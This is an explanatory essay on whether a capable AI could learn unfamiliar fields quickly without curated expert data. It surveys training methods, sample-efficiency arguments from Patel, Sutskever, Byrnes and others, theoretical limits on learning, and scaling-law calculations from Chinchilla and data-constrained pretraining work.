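# Could a capable AI teach itself new fields quickly, without curated expert data?

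## The question, and how AI systems learn today

AI systems today get most of their skills from material that people made: large amounts of text, demonstrations that specialists write for training, and practice tasks that are graded automatically. Researchers and forecasters disagree about whether a capable enough system could learn an unfamiliar field without the specialists' material, the way a bright newcomer does but faster.

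Part of the work in a biology laboratory might be to look at slides and decide whether a dot is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or merely looks like one. A new technician learns this by sitting beside a colleague, trying some examples and hearing why a few answers were wrong, and is soon useful. The textbook way to teach an AI model the task is for engineers to gather labelled images from that laboratory and train the model on them. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) recounts a dinner at which an AI researcher proposed this to a biologist. Patel objects that the training would serve only one laboratory's way of preparing slides, and that a working day holds perhaps a hundred such small tasks, each needing its own training job and differing between people and from day to day. A simpler approach is to show the model a few labelled slides along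 with the question, without any training. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how far this can go.

### The two positions

One side holds that a capable enough system will teach itself. People already do this, which shows it is possible, and they do it without first rehearsing every program they might one day have to use. In Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after initial training), described a system that would gather its own training data from whatever it ran into, work out what problem it faced, and absorb the result without overwriting what it knew before. People on this side disagree about how and when this will happen. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes AI systems first automating AI research and,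 in the process, finding a learning algorithm that needs no more examples per job than a person does. Others think today's language models are the wrong kind of algorithm and expect a successor closer to the brain. Patel, who thinks a self-directed learner would make today's skill-by-skill training pointless, wrote in late 2025 that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years.

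The other side expects progress to continue as it has, through known methods and data for particular fields. Patel makes a strong case for this view, though he doubts it, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). AI companies train models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated settings, and they expect general abilities, such as making progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity, to carry over to work that nobody simulated. On this view, inefficient training hardly matters, because a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The model's weights also don't need to keep changing after release. If new employees take six months to become useful, perhaps a model will one day be able to read six months of documents and conversation at once. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, thinks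 continued scaling will deliver something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". Redwood Research's more cautious *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale* doubts that better training environments will produce a sudden jump. It expects reasonably steady progress, which it still considers fast, from a series of advances that feel momentous to insiders.

The positions would converge if training on enough different tasks produced a model that could learn anything within a session. Known methods would then have produced an AI that can teach itself, and the disagreement would have been about how to get there. Unless that happens, they disagree about whether each new field will keep needing its own data.

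### Four ways a model learns

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. Once a company releases a model, its weights normally stay fixed.

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most data. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an algorithm then nudges the weights to make the right answer likelier. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write the goal of this whole family of methods as finding the weights θ that minimise the average of

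L( f_θ(x_in), x_tar ).

Here f_θ is the network and L measures its error. Each sample x comes from a body of data D, and a rule G splits it into an input x_in and a target x_tar. For text, x_in is the passage so far and x_tar is the next token. People choose both D and G, and Dupoux and colleagues point out that this usually takes considerable expertise and careful fitting to the domain. The raw material, though, is mostly writing that people produced for other reasons.

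Leading AI models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) estimates that a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million words by adulthood. A model trained on 200 trillion tokens therefore gets about a million tokens for every word the person takes in. The person has far better sample efficiency, meaning they need far less data or practice to reach a given level of skill.

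After pre-training, a model can continue almost any text but can't yet do work reliably. Fine-tuning on demonstrations continues the same sort of training on a much smaller set of better examples. For example, a lawyer writes a realistic due-diligence report for a merger, or a former investment banker builds a financial model step by step, and training adjusts the model's weights so that it imitates them more closely. According to Patel, each skill requires at least hundreds of specialists to write example answers, explain their reasoning and draw up grading rubrics, and this industry already earns billions of dollars a year. "Curated expert data" means the demonstrations, worked solutions, grading rubrics and practice tasks that specialists make to train a model in their field, so it excludes textbooks, which are written for students.

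In reinforcement learning the model produces its own attempts. A verifier, which is a program or another model, scores them; a unit test that runs a piece of code is one example and a proof checker is another. Put a verifier together with a simulated setting, say a code repository with a feature missing, and the result is a training environment. The model generates hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, and training changes the weights so that whatever scored well becomes more likely. Formally, the aim is a policy (a rule for acting) that maximises the expected value of

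Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t),

the sum over time steps t of the reward r for taking action a in state s, with later rewards shrunk by a factor γ below 1. Nobody has to write out a solution. People do have to supply r, which means deciding what counts as success, and they usually build the setting as well.

They often have to supply demonstrations beforehand too, because a model that never succeeds has no successes to learn from. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a task, it has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. If its chance is one in a billion, that falls to about one in a million, and the computation is almost certainly wasted. This is why Patel thinks reinforcement learning has increased the demand for expert examples rather than replaced them.

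In-context learning does not change a model's weights. The user puts instructions, examples or whole manuals into the context window, the text that a model can read at once, and the model does the new task better. With this method, models come closest to learning from as few examples as a person needs. The material can range from three labelled slides to a shelf of books. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, could already hold around two million tokens, which Transformer equates to 25 novels.

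Learning from the context window takes far more storage per token than training does. Patel calculates that the weights of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, come to about 0.075 bits per token of training text, while each token in the context window takes up 320 kilobytes, roughly 35 million times as much. This learning is also temporary. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes how a language model keeps nothing from an explanation once the user opens a new conversation, unless the product has saved notes and feeds them back in. People disagree about whether such notes could ever be enough. Steven Byrnes, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), doubts that a model with fixed weights could get far in linear algebra from textbooks alone, while one commenter replied that notes the model writes for itself might work.

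### What "without curated expert data" can mean

Dupoux and colleagues conclude that present AI systems outsource their learning to human experts. But the experts supply several things, and a system could do without one of them while still depending on the rest. "Without expert data" may mean without expert demonstrations, without human-made tasks or graders, or without any human text at all.

AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that mastered chess and Go, learned by playing against itself, without human games to copy or human text to read. It still needed human-made tasks and graders, because people gave it the rules of each game and the definition of a win. A language model that read a field's textbooks, set its own exercises and checked its own answers would need no human tasks or graders, but it would depend entirely on human text. A model that practises programming against unit tests needs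 no new demonstrations, but it does need engineers to write the tests. Even a model trained without new demonstrations may have already seen thousands of worked examples from the field in its pre-training text.

The laboratory technician fails all of these tests, having learned from a colleague's demonstration, a colleague's marking and years of schoolbooks. So anyone who insists that a machine learn with no human text is asking for more than human specialists manage. The technician differs from the model in needing only a handful of slides, which nobody had formatted for the purpose. For questions about ordinary jobs, doing without human-made tasks and graders is probably the condition that matters most, because there is plenty of text and there are plenty of people at work to observe, but very few automatic markers.

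### What "quickly" can mean

Fast learning can mean learning from few examples, with little computation, or in little calendar time. Improving one can make another worse.

EfficientZero, a game-playing program from a few years after AlphaZero, used extra computation to learn from less play. After two hours on an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a novice who had practiced for the same time. But it simulated dozens of steps for every step it took in the real game, so, as Patel remarks, whether it needed less practice than the person depends on whether simulated steps count. A contributor to the discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* expects that whatever algorithm is missing for human-like learning in general will also require more computation of some form.

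Calendar time may not track either of these. Suppose a person needs 500 hours of practice to become competent at a task and a model needs 1,000 times as much, or 500,000 hours. If 10,000 copies of the model practice at once, each at human pace, and pool what they learn, they finish in 50 hours, or about two days. The person, practicing 40 hours a week, needs twelve and a half weeks. The model finishes first because it has 10,000 copies practicing in parallel, ten times as many as it needs to match the person's 500 hours, and because they run around the clock.

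The method works only where many copies of a model can attempt the same problem from the same starting point. Patel calls such fields "grindable", and he uses the idea to explain why models had, by mid-2026, improved more slowly at operating ordinary software than at programming. Success is easy to check in both, but a thousand copies can each work on an identical code repository, whereas Amazon would soon detect and block a thousand copies trying the same checkout. Engineers get round this by building imitations of apps such as Gmail and Slack. This is laborious, but Patel expects it to get easier as models become able to write the imitations themselves.

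Court cases, elections and new businesses are harder to learn from. Each attempt takes months or years, nobody can replay it to test a different choice, and circumstances have changed by the next one. Suppose a campaign manager becomes good after ten Senate races. A model that needs a thousand times as many attempts would need 10,000 races. The United States holds about 34 every two years, so that would take nearly six centuries, and running more copies of the model would not create more races to practise on.

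Many jobs fall somewhere in between, because thousands of people are doing them at any moment. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in one occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras, four months would yield about 300 years of experience. That would be ample for an AI that learns as efficiently as a person, which Forethought assumes. If the AI instead needed a thousand times as much experience as a person, the same recordings would be worth about four months of one person's experience, roughly the length of a probation period in most professions.

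### Where the predictions differ

Both sides expect models to keep improving at programming and mathematics, where verifiers are plentiful, so further gains there would do little to show which side is right. Their predictions differ for fields where nobody has built training material.

If capable systems will teach themselves, then one should expect the following:

- A model enters a field with no purpose-made tasks, gets the manuals and corrections that a new employee would get, and reaches a professional standard after roughly a new employee's amount of experience.
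- It also picks up the particulars of one workplace, such as how this laboratory prepares its slides, and keeps them.
- Fields that lag today catch up more or less together. Robotics should be among them, since a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, which suggests that the hardware is not the main obstacle.
- Companies buy less expert data for particular skills while their models go on getting better. This is the loosest of the four. Patel reads today's heavy buying as a sign that the companies themselves do not expect a self-teacher soon, but even a model that could learn Excel on the job might come with Excel built in, because teaching it once is cheaper than teaching it again in every office.

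If gains will keep coming through known methods and field-specific data, the pattern should look different:

- Progress follows the supply of data, verifiers and replayable simulators. A field moves soon after someone builds these for it and lags until then.
- Skill falls away with distance from the training tasks, and wider training pushes that boundary out gradually, without a moment at which it disappears.
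- Work with slow, one-off feedback comes last, however many copies of the model a company can afford to run.

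## The case from principle that a machine could teach itself

People learn unfamiliar fields all the time, and whatever goes on in their heads when they do so is a physical process. Most arguments that a machine could teach itself start there. Set out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. The human brain is a physical system that learns.
2. People use it to master fields that evolution never prepared them for, such as algebra, programming and flying a helicopter.
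3. Humanity as a whole built language, mathematics and science, and had no outside teacher to learn them from.
4. So there is at least one learning algorithm that can take a physical system into new fields without material from outside experts.
5. A computer could run that algorithm, or another that does the same job.

The philosopher David Chalmers defends a similar argument in *The Singularity* (2010). If the brain is a machine, and people will one day be able to emulate it, then the emulation will be an AI. In his version, nobody has to understand how the brain learns, because a faithful enough copy would learn anyway.

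Language is a good example of learning without a teacher. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) points out that children who grow up without a grammatical language around them will invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained only on ungrammatical text would not start producing grammatical language.

This is hard to fault as a proof that such a machine is possible, but it doesn't show when one will be built. People could see from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, and by "before long" Chalmers means within centuries. The argument also leaves open whether today's methods will get there. Byrnes and Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, both think current algorithms lack something fundamental. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Byrnes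 infers that much better algorithms are waiting to be found, while Bouchard infers that human-level AI isn't close, because nobody knows what is missing. Byrnes replied, reasonably, that the two views are compatible.

The steps about people also conflate two different achievements. A student who learns calculus in a year has a teacher, a textbook and exercises with answers. Newton and Leibniz had no calculus teacher, but they built on two thousand years of earlier mathematics. People have shown that a learner can learn a field quickly with help, and that a civilisation can develop one without help over many generations, but nobody has yet done it both quickly and without help.

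People may be able to do without an outside teacher partly because they are born with internal signals of success and error. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* divides an AI system into its architecture, its learning rule and the training signals that define success and error for it. On this account, researchers have largely mastered the first two but have barely explored the training signals. The brain probably has many highly specific ones, which evolution built to train different parts of the cortex. If this is right, engineers would have to give a machine something equivalent.

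People have long disagreed about how much of human ability evolution supplied. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts two views. On the "evolved modularity" view, the brain is a messy collection of specialized mechanisms that learning only adjusts. On the "universal learner" view, one learning algorithm, running across a fairly uniform cortex, produces most of the brain's abilities. The more modular the brain is, the weaker the case for a single algorithm that can learn everything. But nobody is born with a module for programming, so people must learn it using abilities that evolved for some other purpose.

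### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence, stressed this point in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Seeing and walking have been useful for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution may have given people most of what they need for those. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because of excellent eyesight, and Sutskever thinks that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people in the same way. If people learn those quickly and reliably too, he reasons, they might "have better machine learning, period".

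The argument's weakness is that someone learning a new skill can draw on abilities they already have. Someone who takes up programming at twenty already has language, planning and two decades of experience. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that the teenager's lessons are fine-tuning at the end of a very long pre-training run, so it's unfair to compare them with training a network from scratch.

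Byrnes replied in the comments with a thought experiment that also gives the machine years of general experience. Suppose engineers let a generic learning algorithm spend the equivalent of eighteen years roaming virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then gave it thirty hours in real cars. No algorithm known today would learn to drive competently this way. If one could, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what the self-driving companies did. The post's author gave a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing algorithm could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving. That would be impressive, since a teenager has had more total experience, but all of the algorithm's experience would be driving. It wouldn't show that the algorithm could use general experience to learn an unfamiliar skill,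 which is the ability in dispute.

Sutskever explains what models lack by comparing two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever likens today's models to the first student, but with even more training, since companies collect every past contest problem, generate variations and train on all of them. On this view, it's unsurprising that the resulting skill carries over poorly to other work.

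Most people would pick the same student, but because learning something in 100 hours is a sign of talent. The story doesn't show that the drill did any harm, or explain what the talented student has. When Patel asked, Sutskever called it the "it" factor and recalled a fellow undergraduate who had it. For a student, 10,000 hours of contest practice take years, but a company can drill one model in thousands of subjects. So a model that learns like the first student is at a real disadvantage only where nobody can provide the drill.

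Sutskever hopes to build a learner rather than a finished expert. He thinks the term "artificial general intelligence" caught on as a reaction to narrow programs such as chess engines, and that it sets too high a standard. Even a human being wouldn't qualify, since each person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on learning more. He proposes instead "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", who knows rather little and can be sent off to become a programmer or a doctor. Once released, it would spend a period learning on the job by trial and error.

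Such a learner needs some way to judge its own work. Sutskever suggests a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is in. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a learner driver can sense a bad turn without an examiner. He suspects that emotions serve partly as a value function in people. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose socks. That fits the idea that evolution supplied people with graders. But he doesn't think value functions are the missing piece, because they only speed up what reinforcement learning could do without them. He says he has ideas about the deeper principle but can't discuss them, so outsiders can't assess the most important part of his case.

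He concedes that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make a machine learner expensive but still possible. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated very roughly that the computation in one human lifetime comes to 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost about $200,000 to run in mid-2025. Another asked why the comparison should be with one lifetime rather than the whole of evolution, which had far more data. If much of what makes people good learners is in the genome, a machine might have to repeat some of evolution's search, and nobody knows how much.

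### Training a model to learn

Rafael Rafailov, a researcher at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, thinks the missing ability could come from training much like today's. At a conference in October 2025, VentureBeat reported, he predicted that the first superintelligence would be a "superhuman learner" that would propose theories, design experiments to check them, and repeat. He said that every day is current models' first day on the job, because they keep nothing from one session to the next.

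Rafailov blames the way companies set up the training. They give a model one hard mathematics problem, reward it for the answer, and discard any useful ideas it produced along the way before moving to the next problem. He would instead have the model work through a graduate textbook, chapter by chapter and exercise by exercise, and reward it for how much it improved. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. He believes most of the engineering is already in place and that the missing pieces are the right data and objectives. With enough computing power and broad enough coverage, a general learning algorithm could emerge from training, just as general reasoning emerged from practice on mathematics and code.

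Meta-learning works on a small scale. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) compared ordinary networks with networks that had first gone through long training in how to learn. The ordinary networks could learn a wide range of things but needed a lot of data, while the meta-trained ones needed little data but could learn only within their own domain. Rafailov is betting that much wider training will produce systems that can learn a wide range of things from little data. That may happen, but the 2019 systems are not evidence that it will.

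His proposal also still needs human material, in the form of tests. If the reward is how much a model's score improves between the start and end of a chapter, somebody has to provide tests that measure the improvement, in enough fields that the habit of learning carries over to new ones. That might be very good value. A company would pay for a broad education once, the model would then learn further fields by itself, and the two sides' positions would converge.

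### An algorithm nobody has found yet

Byrnes expects something more radical. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models don't have. The human cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. Its design has to fit in a rather small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet this one design produced farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, and none has led to a simulation that does anything useful. Byrnes infers that a powerful algorithm is still to be discovered.

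Byrnes contrasts three expectations about how AI will enter a new line of work, such as industrial design. Many economists expect people to do a research project to adapt it. Researchers who expect language models to become very powerful think other AIs will do that project. Byrnes thinks there will be no project. Eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and when one of them wants to take up industrial design, that person "can just figure it out".

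An obvious objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes answers that people have missed simple ideas before, such as putting wheels on suitcases, and that when he wrote, nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. He concedes that technologies with so much profit at stake rarely make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier, but he gives more weight to the example of the cortex.

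Commenters questioned the word "simple". They argued that evolution proceeds by small changes, so the brain's algorithm probably accumulated from parts that were each useful when they appeared. If there are twenty such parts, researchers might find a few at a time and AI would improve by degrees. Byrnes replied that an incomplete set wouldn't do anything impressive that language models can't do already. Another commenter doubted that the key algorithm is in the cortex, which seems to do roughly what language models do, and suggested the older regions beneath it instead. The successor would then be a language model with extra parts. The existence of human beings is compatible with all of these possibilities. Byrnes also says he won't defend his belief that language models will never be enough, and a reader who doesn't share it has much less reason to expect a new kind of algorithm to matter.

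Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised a different objection in the comments, that it may not matter much whether AIs learn the way people do. Byrnes gave the example of an AI that has to run a restaurant. He said that people who expect progress from language models would train on a mass of emails and files from successful restaurateurs, or build a simulated restaurant for practice, though no human owner has ever needed to do either. Greenblatt answered that people go to school, which is also a training programme, and would probably gain from making their own practice material if one person's learning could serve for millions. He argued that if AIs can build their own training quickly and cheaply, they will still end up able to run a restaurant. He added that a really capable AI could manage one without any of this, though it might still do better with it.

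Byrnes agreed that if the preparation is always quick, cheap and possible, how it happens hardly matters for the speed of progress. But he said it often isn't quick or cheap, and sometimes the training data don't exist. He also objected to talk of sample efficiency in such cases, since people regularly do things that nobody has done before and for which there are no samples. Greenblatt thought that where both people and AIs have to learn, one could still compare how much they get out of the same data.

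This exchange is closer to the real disagreement than the general argument about brains is. Greenblatt's route requires AIs to make good practice material for a field they don't yet understand, including a way to tell good work from bad. A model could build much of a restaurant simulation from what people have written about menus, staffing and rent, but it is much less obvious how it would simulate a trade whose skills nobody has written down.

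### What a digital learner could add

Even a machine that learned only as well as a person would have advantages over people. Byrnes lists more neurons, greater speed, copying, and the ability to merge what different copies have learned. In his example, an AI that has never encountered cryptocurrency spends a day reading about it and trying out the code. At the AI's speed, that day amounts to months or years of study, and it ends up understanding the subject more deeply than any human expert.

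Cryptocurrency is a good example for this claim because it consists of text and code, which a fast AI can read quickly. The same AI running a restaurant would still have to wait for each day's customers, though being a hundred times faster would give it more time to think about each result, which could make each result more useful.

Once one copy has a skill, spreading it to the others takes almost no effort, but copying helps less with acquiring the skill in the first place. Sutskever told Patel that he expected diminishing returns even from copies of himself, because research benefits from people who think differently. A thousand identical learners tend to try the same things and overlook the same things. They gain more when they work in different places and gather different experience, though how much more depends on whether they can combine what they learn.

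Patel gave this great weight. He argued that if copies of one model learned every job in the economy at the same time and pooled the results, the combined model would in effect be superintelligent, even if nobody improved its learning algorithm. Sutskever expected companies to specialise instead, because becoming outstanding at, say, litigation would take so much computation and experience that rivals wouldn't want to repeat it. Patel pointed out that a single company could put a copy into every job. Sutskever called that a valid argument but said his intuition was still strongly against it.

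Both assume that merging works. Suppose every copy starts with the weights θ, and after a month of work copy *i* has the weights θ + Δᵢ. The simplest way to merge the copies is to average the changes Δᵢ and add the result to θ. Large training runs already do this over very short intervals, when many processors work on different batches of data and combine their adjustments at each step. But after a month apart, the changes may conflict. If one laboratory's stain makes a macrophage look dark and another's makes it look pale, the average of two copies, each well trained in one of these laboratories, could be worse than either. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem, called negative transfer. Training on several tasks helps when they have a common structure, but it can do damage when they compete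 for the same weights. Copies could more safely swap written notes, as colleagues do, but they would lose much of the advantage that digital learners were supposed to have.

### Limits on any learner

Some limits apply however clever the learner is. The best known is the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 and which Goldfeder and colleagues rely on. No learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a learner has seen all of a laboratory's slides except ten and must identify which of those ten show a macrophage. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers. If all are equally likely, the earlier slides carry no information about the last ten, and every method, including tossing a coin, gets five right on average.

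On real slides, macrophages resemble one another, and a learner that assumes so will do well. The theorem rules out learning without assumptions, but it leaves room for a learner whose assumptions suit every field that people care about. Commenters on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* bring up an idealised example, Solomonoff induction. It considers every computer program that might be generating the data, and gives a program of *n* bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that simple explanations count for more. Suppose it predicts a series of yes-or-no outcomes by weighted vote. Whenever the vote is wrong, programs holding at least half of the remaining weight have made a false prediction and drop out. The true program never drops out, so if it is *K* bits long, its weight stays at 2⁻ᴷ. Because the total weight starts at no more than 1 and at least halves with each error, the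 learner can make at most *K* mistakes. A simple pattern in any field therefore takes few examples to learn. However, the method needs infinite computation, so any real machine has to use an approximation, and the theory doesn't guarantee that a good one is feasible to compute.

A learner is also limited by the need to gather evidence. It can't work out by thought alone how one laboratory prepares its slides, or whether a new drug damages the liver. If it has narrowed a question down to 1,000 equally likely explanations, it needs about ten yes-or-no results to pick out the right one, because nine results can distinguish only 512 cases. A learner that chose its experiments badly might need hundreds. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, notes that choosing what to learn about can in theory bring an exponential reduction of this kind, though children don't seem to explore in anything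 like the optimal way. But no learner can get much below ten. If each result takes a six-month trial and determines what to test next, finding the answer takes about five years, however capable the learner is.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, go further and dispute that people are general learners. People feel general, they argue, because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Evolution fitted them for survival in the physical world, and they adapt well only to tasks near that range. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but he is bad at chess compared with a modern chess program, which isn't very hard to write. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued similarly on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, so he expects better and better gadgets rather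 than a "wonder algorithm".

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis argued that, given enough time, memory and data, a brain can learn anything that a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough time, memory or data, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

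They are probably right about the sliver, but a self-teaching machine wouldn't need more than that, since the sliver includes medicine, law and plumbing. The chess example is also weaker than it looks. It shows that even the best people play poorly by a computer's standards, but the existence argument depends on people being able to learn a game that evolution never prepared them for and play it decently after modest practice.

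The paper ends up close to Sutskever's position. It proposes that researchers aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to outperform people at anything they can do, and to do useful tasks beyond that. It would measure this intelligence by how fast the system learns new skills. The main difference from Sutskever is that the paper expects many specialised systems. It argues that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry, because with limited resources a specialist will normally beat a generalist. That is a good reason to keep the trained systems separate, but one learning algorithm could still produce both, much as one kind of brain produces surgeons and plumbers.

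## Whether trends in today's methods show what later methods can do

To find out whether today's methods lead to a self-teaching AI, one could measure how they improve as companies scale them up, then extrapolate the trend. A well-known formula makes this easy to try for sample efficiency.

### How far a bigger model can replace data

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (another word for weights), on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. They summarised the results as

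L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, since no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are penalties, one for having too few parameters and one for having too little data. The published exponents were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Researchers call this the Chinchilla formula, after a model the team trained based on its findings.

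Bigger models learn more from each token, so perhaps a big enough model would need as little text as a person does. Patel estimates that the largest models have about 5 trillion parameters and the brain has 100 trillion synapses, a gap that a few years of growth might close. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he tests the idea by calculating how much less data a company would need if it could have as many parameters as it liked. His short derivation gives a roughly tenfold reduction.

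Training takes an amount of computation proportional to N × D. On a fixed budget, a company reaches the lowest loss when a 1 per cent increase in N would help exactly as much as a 1 per cent increase in D, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At this compute-optimal point, the parameter penalty is β/α times the data penalty. Now let N grow without limit. The parameter penalty vanishes, so the model can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data D′, for which the data penalty alone equals the two old penalties together:

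B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

Rearranging gives the saving:

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the published exponents, this comes to about 8.5, so a model that needed 10 trillion tokens would still need about 1.2 trillion. A, B and E cancel, so the result is the same for small and large models.

The published exponents were somewhat wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the position and colour of each dot in a chart, and fitted the formula again. One of the original team's lead authors later explained that their fitting program had stopped too early. The original paper had also rounded the exponents. The new values, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, give a saving of about 7.1. Patel says that other constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. This can be proved for the data exponent, β, because however small it is, the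 saving stays below e^(1/α), which is about 19 when α is 0.34.

The saving in data is larger for models trained past the compute-optimal point, and companies often train past it because a small model is cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts current practice for such models at about 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with a compute-optimal ratio of about 20. At that ratio, a model with 8 billion parameters is trained on 16 trillion tokens. By the refitted formula, a model with unlimited parameters would reach the same loss with about 91 billion tokens, a reduction by a factor of 175. Most of that reduction comes from undoing the choice of a small model, since a balanced model of 34 billion parameters would need only about 650 billion tokens. Going beyond the balanced size accounts for the remaining factor of seven.

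Patel estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than current models, and infers that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether". If the gap is near the upper end of that range, he is right that adding parameters to current models won't close it.

The formula can't show how hard it would be to find a method that follows a different curve, because it describes one family of networks, trained in one way, on text that each model saw once. It is also unreliable when there are very few tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because the formula fitted them badly, and some of these had losses up to 70 per cent higher than other models with similar budgets. Patel's calculation assumes unlimited parameters, which would mean even fewer tokens per parameter. His arithmetic is consistent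 with expecting a self-teaching AI next year or none for decades.

### Holding the data fixed

A company that has run out of new text can still spend more computation on the text it has. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training computation grows fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by 3 per cent, so running out of text is becoming a practical problem. The simplest remedy is to train on the same text repeatedly. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), earlier work found that up to four passes were nearly as good as fresh text, but that the benefit of further passes shrank quickly.

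Kim and colleagues gave their models 200 million tokens of web text and set no limit on computation. With the usual settings, extra passes over the text and extra parameters helped at first but then hurt performance, because the models began to memorise the text. Much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that discourages memorising by pulling the weights towards zero during training, fixed this. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the normal one. With this change, bigger models always did better. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped further, probably because each model picks up different features of the same text.

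The researchers estimate that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match an average of infinitely many, infinitely large models, a figure that depends on two rounds of extrapolation. The best system they built, an average of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the ordinary recipe with 3.75 times as much text. A single small model trained on text generated by an average of eight models kept 83 per cent of the improvement, so most of the gain does not require running several models.

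Their experiment with mathematics is closer to the question of learning a new field, because it started with a model already trained on general text. They continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, using repeated passes and an average of eight copies. It scored 40.6 per cent across three mathematics tests. The ordinary method reached 39.2 per cent with the full 73 billion tokens, so Kim and colleagues report a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed. The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, since processing the text in smaller batches raised the ordinary method's score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent. The new method also still used a lot of mathematical text, equivalent to 20,000 textbooks if a textbook runs to 200,000 tokens.

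Later work has gone further with even less text. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. Every two passes through the text, they saved a copy, then raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) to push the model towards a different solution. After a warm-up, each copy learned from its predecessor's predictions as well as from the text. This works because the predictions show which wrong answers were nearly right, while the text shows only which word came next. Finally, they combined the copies, giving more weight to those that improved the combination most. After 960 passes, the system matched what a standard baseline would reach with 12.9 times as much text, or 16 times as much measured by average score on three tests. Averaging eight separately trained models had already given a roughly tenfold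 gain on the first measure.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) got a smaller gain in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* by hiding random words in the training text, so that the model couldn't rely as heavily on passages it had memorised. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much data. These figures can't all be multiplied together, because the teams started from different baselines and some of the techniques overlap.

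Xu and colleagues also found that the Chinchilla formula has the wrong form for this kind of training. Because it adds the two penalties separately, it implies that a shortage of data raises the loss of a large model exactly as much as that of a small one. In their experiments, the increase was greater for larger models. Kim and colleagues found that, with proper weight decay, the benefit of extra parameters followed an exponent of 1.02, against 0.34 in the Chinchilla work. Fairly simple changes to training, without a new kind of network, were therefore enough to change the scaling curve, which is a reason not to treat the eightfold saving as a limit.

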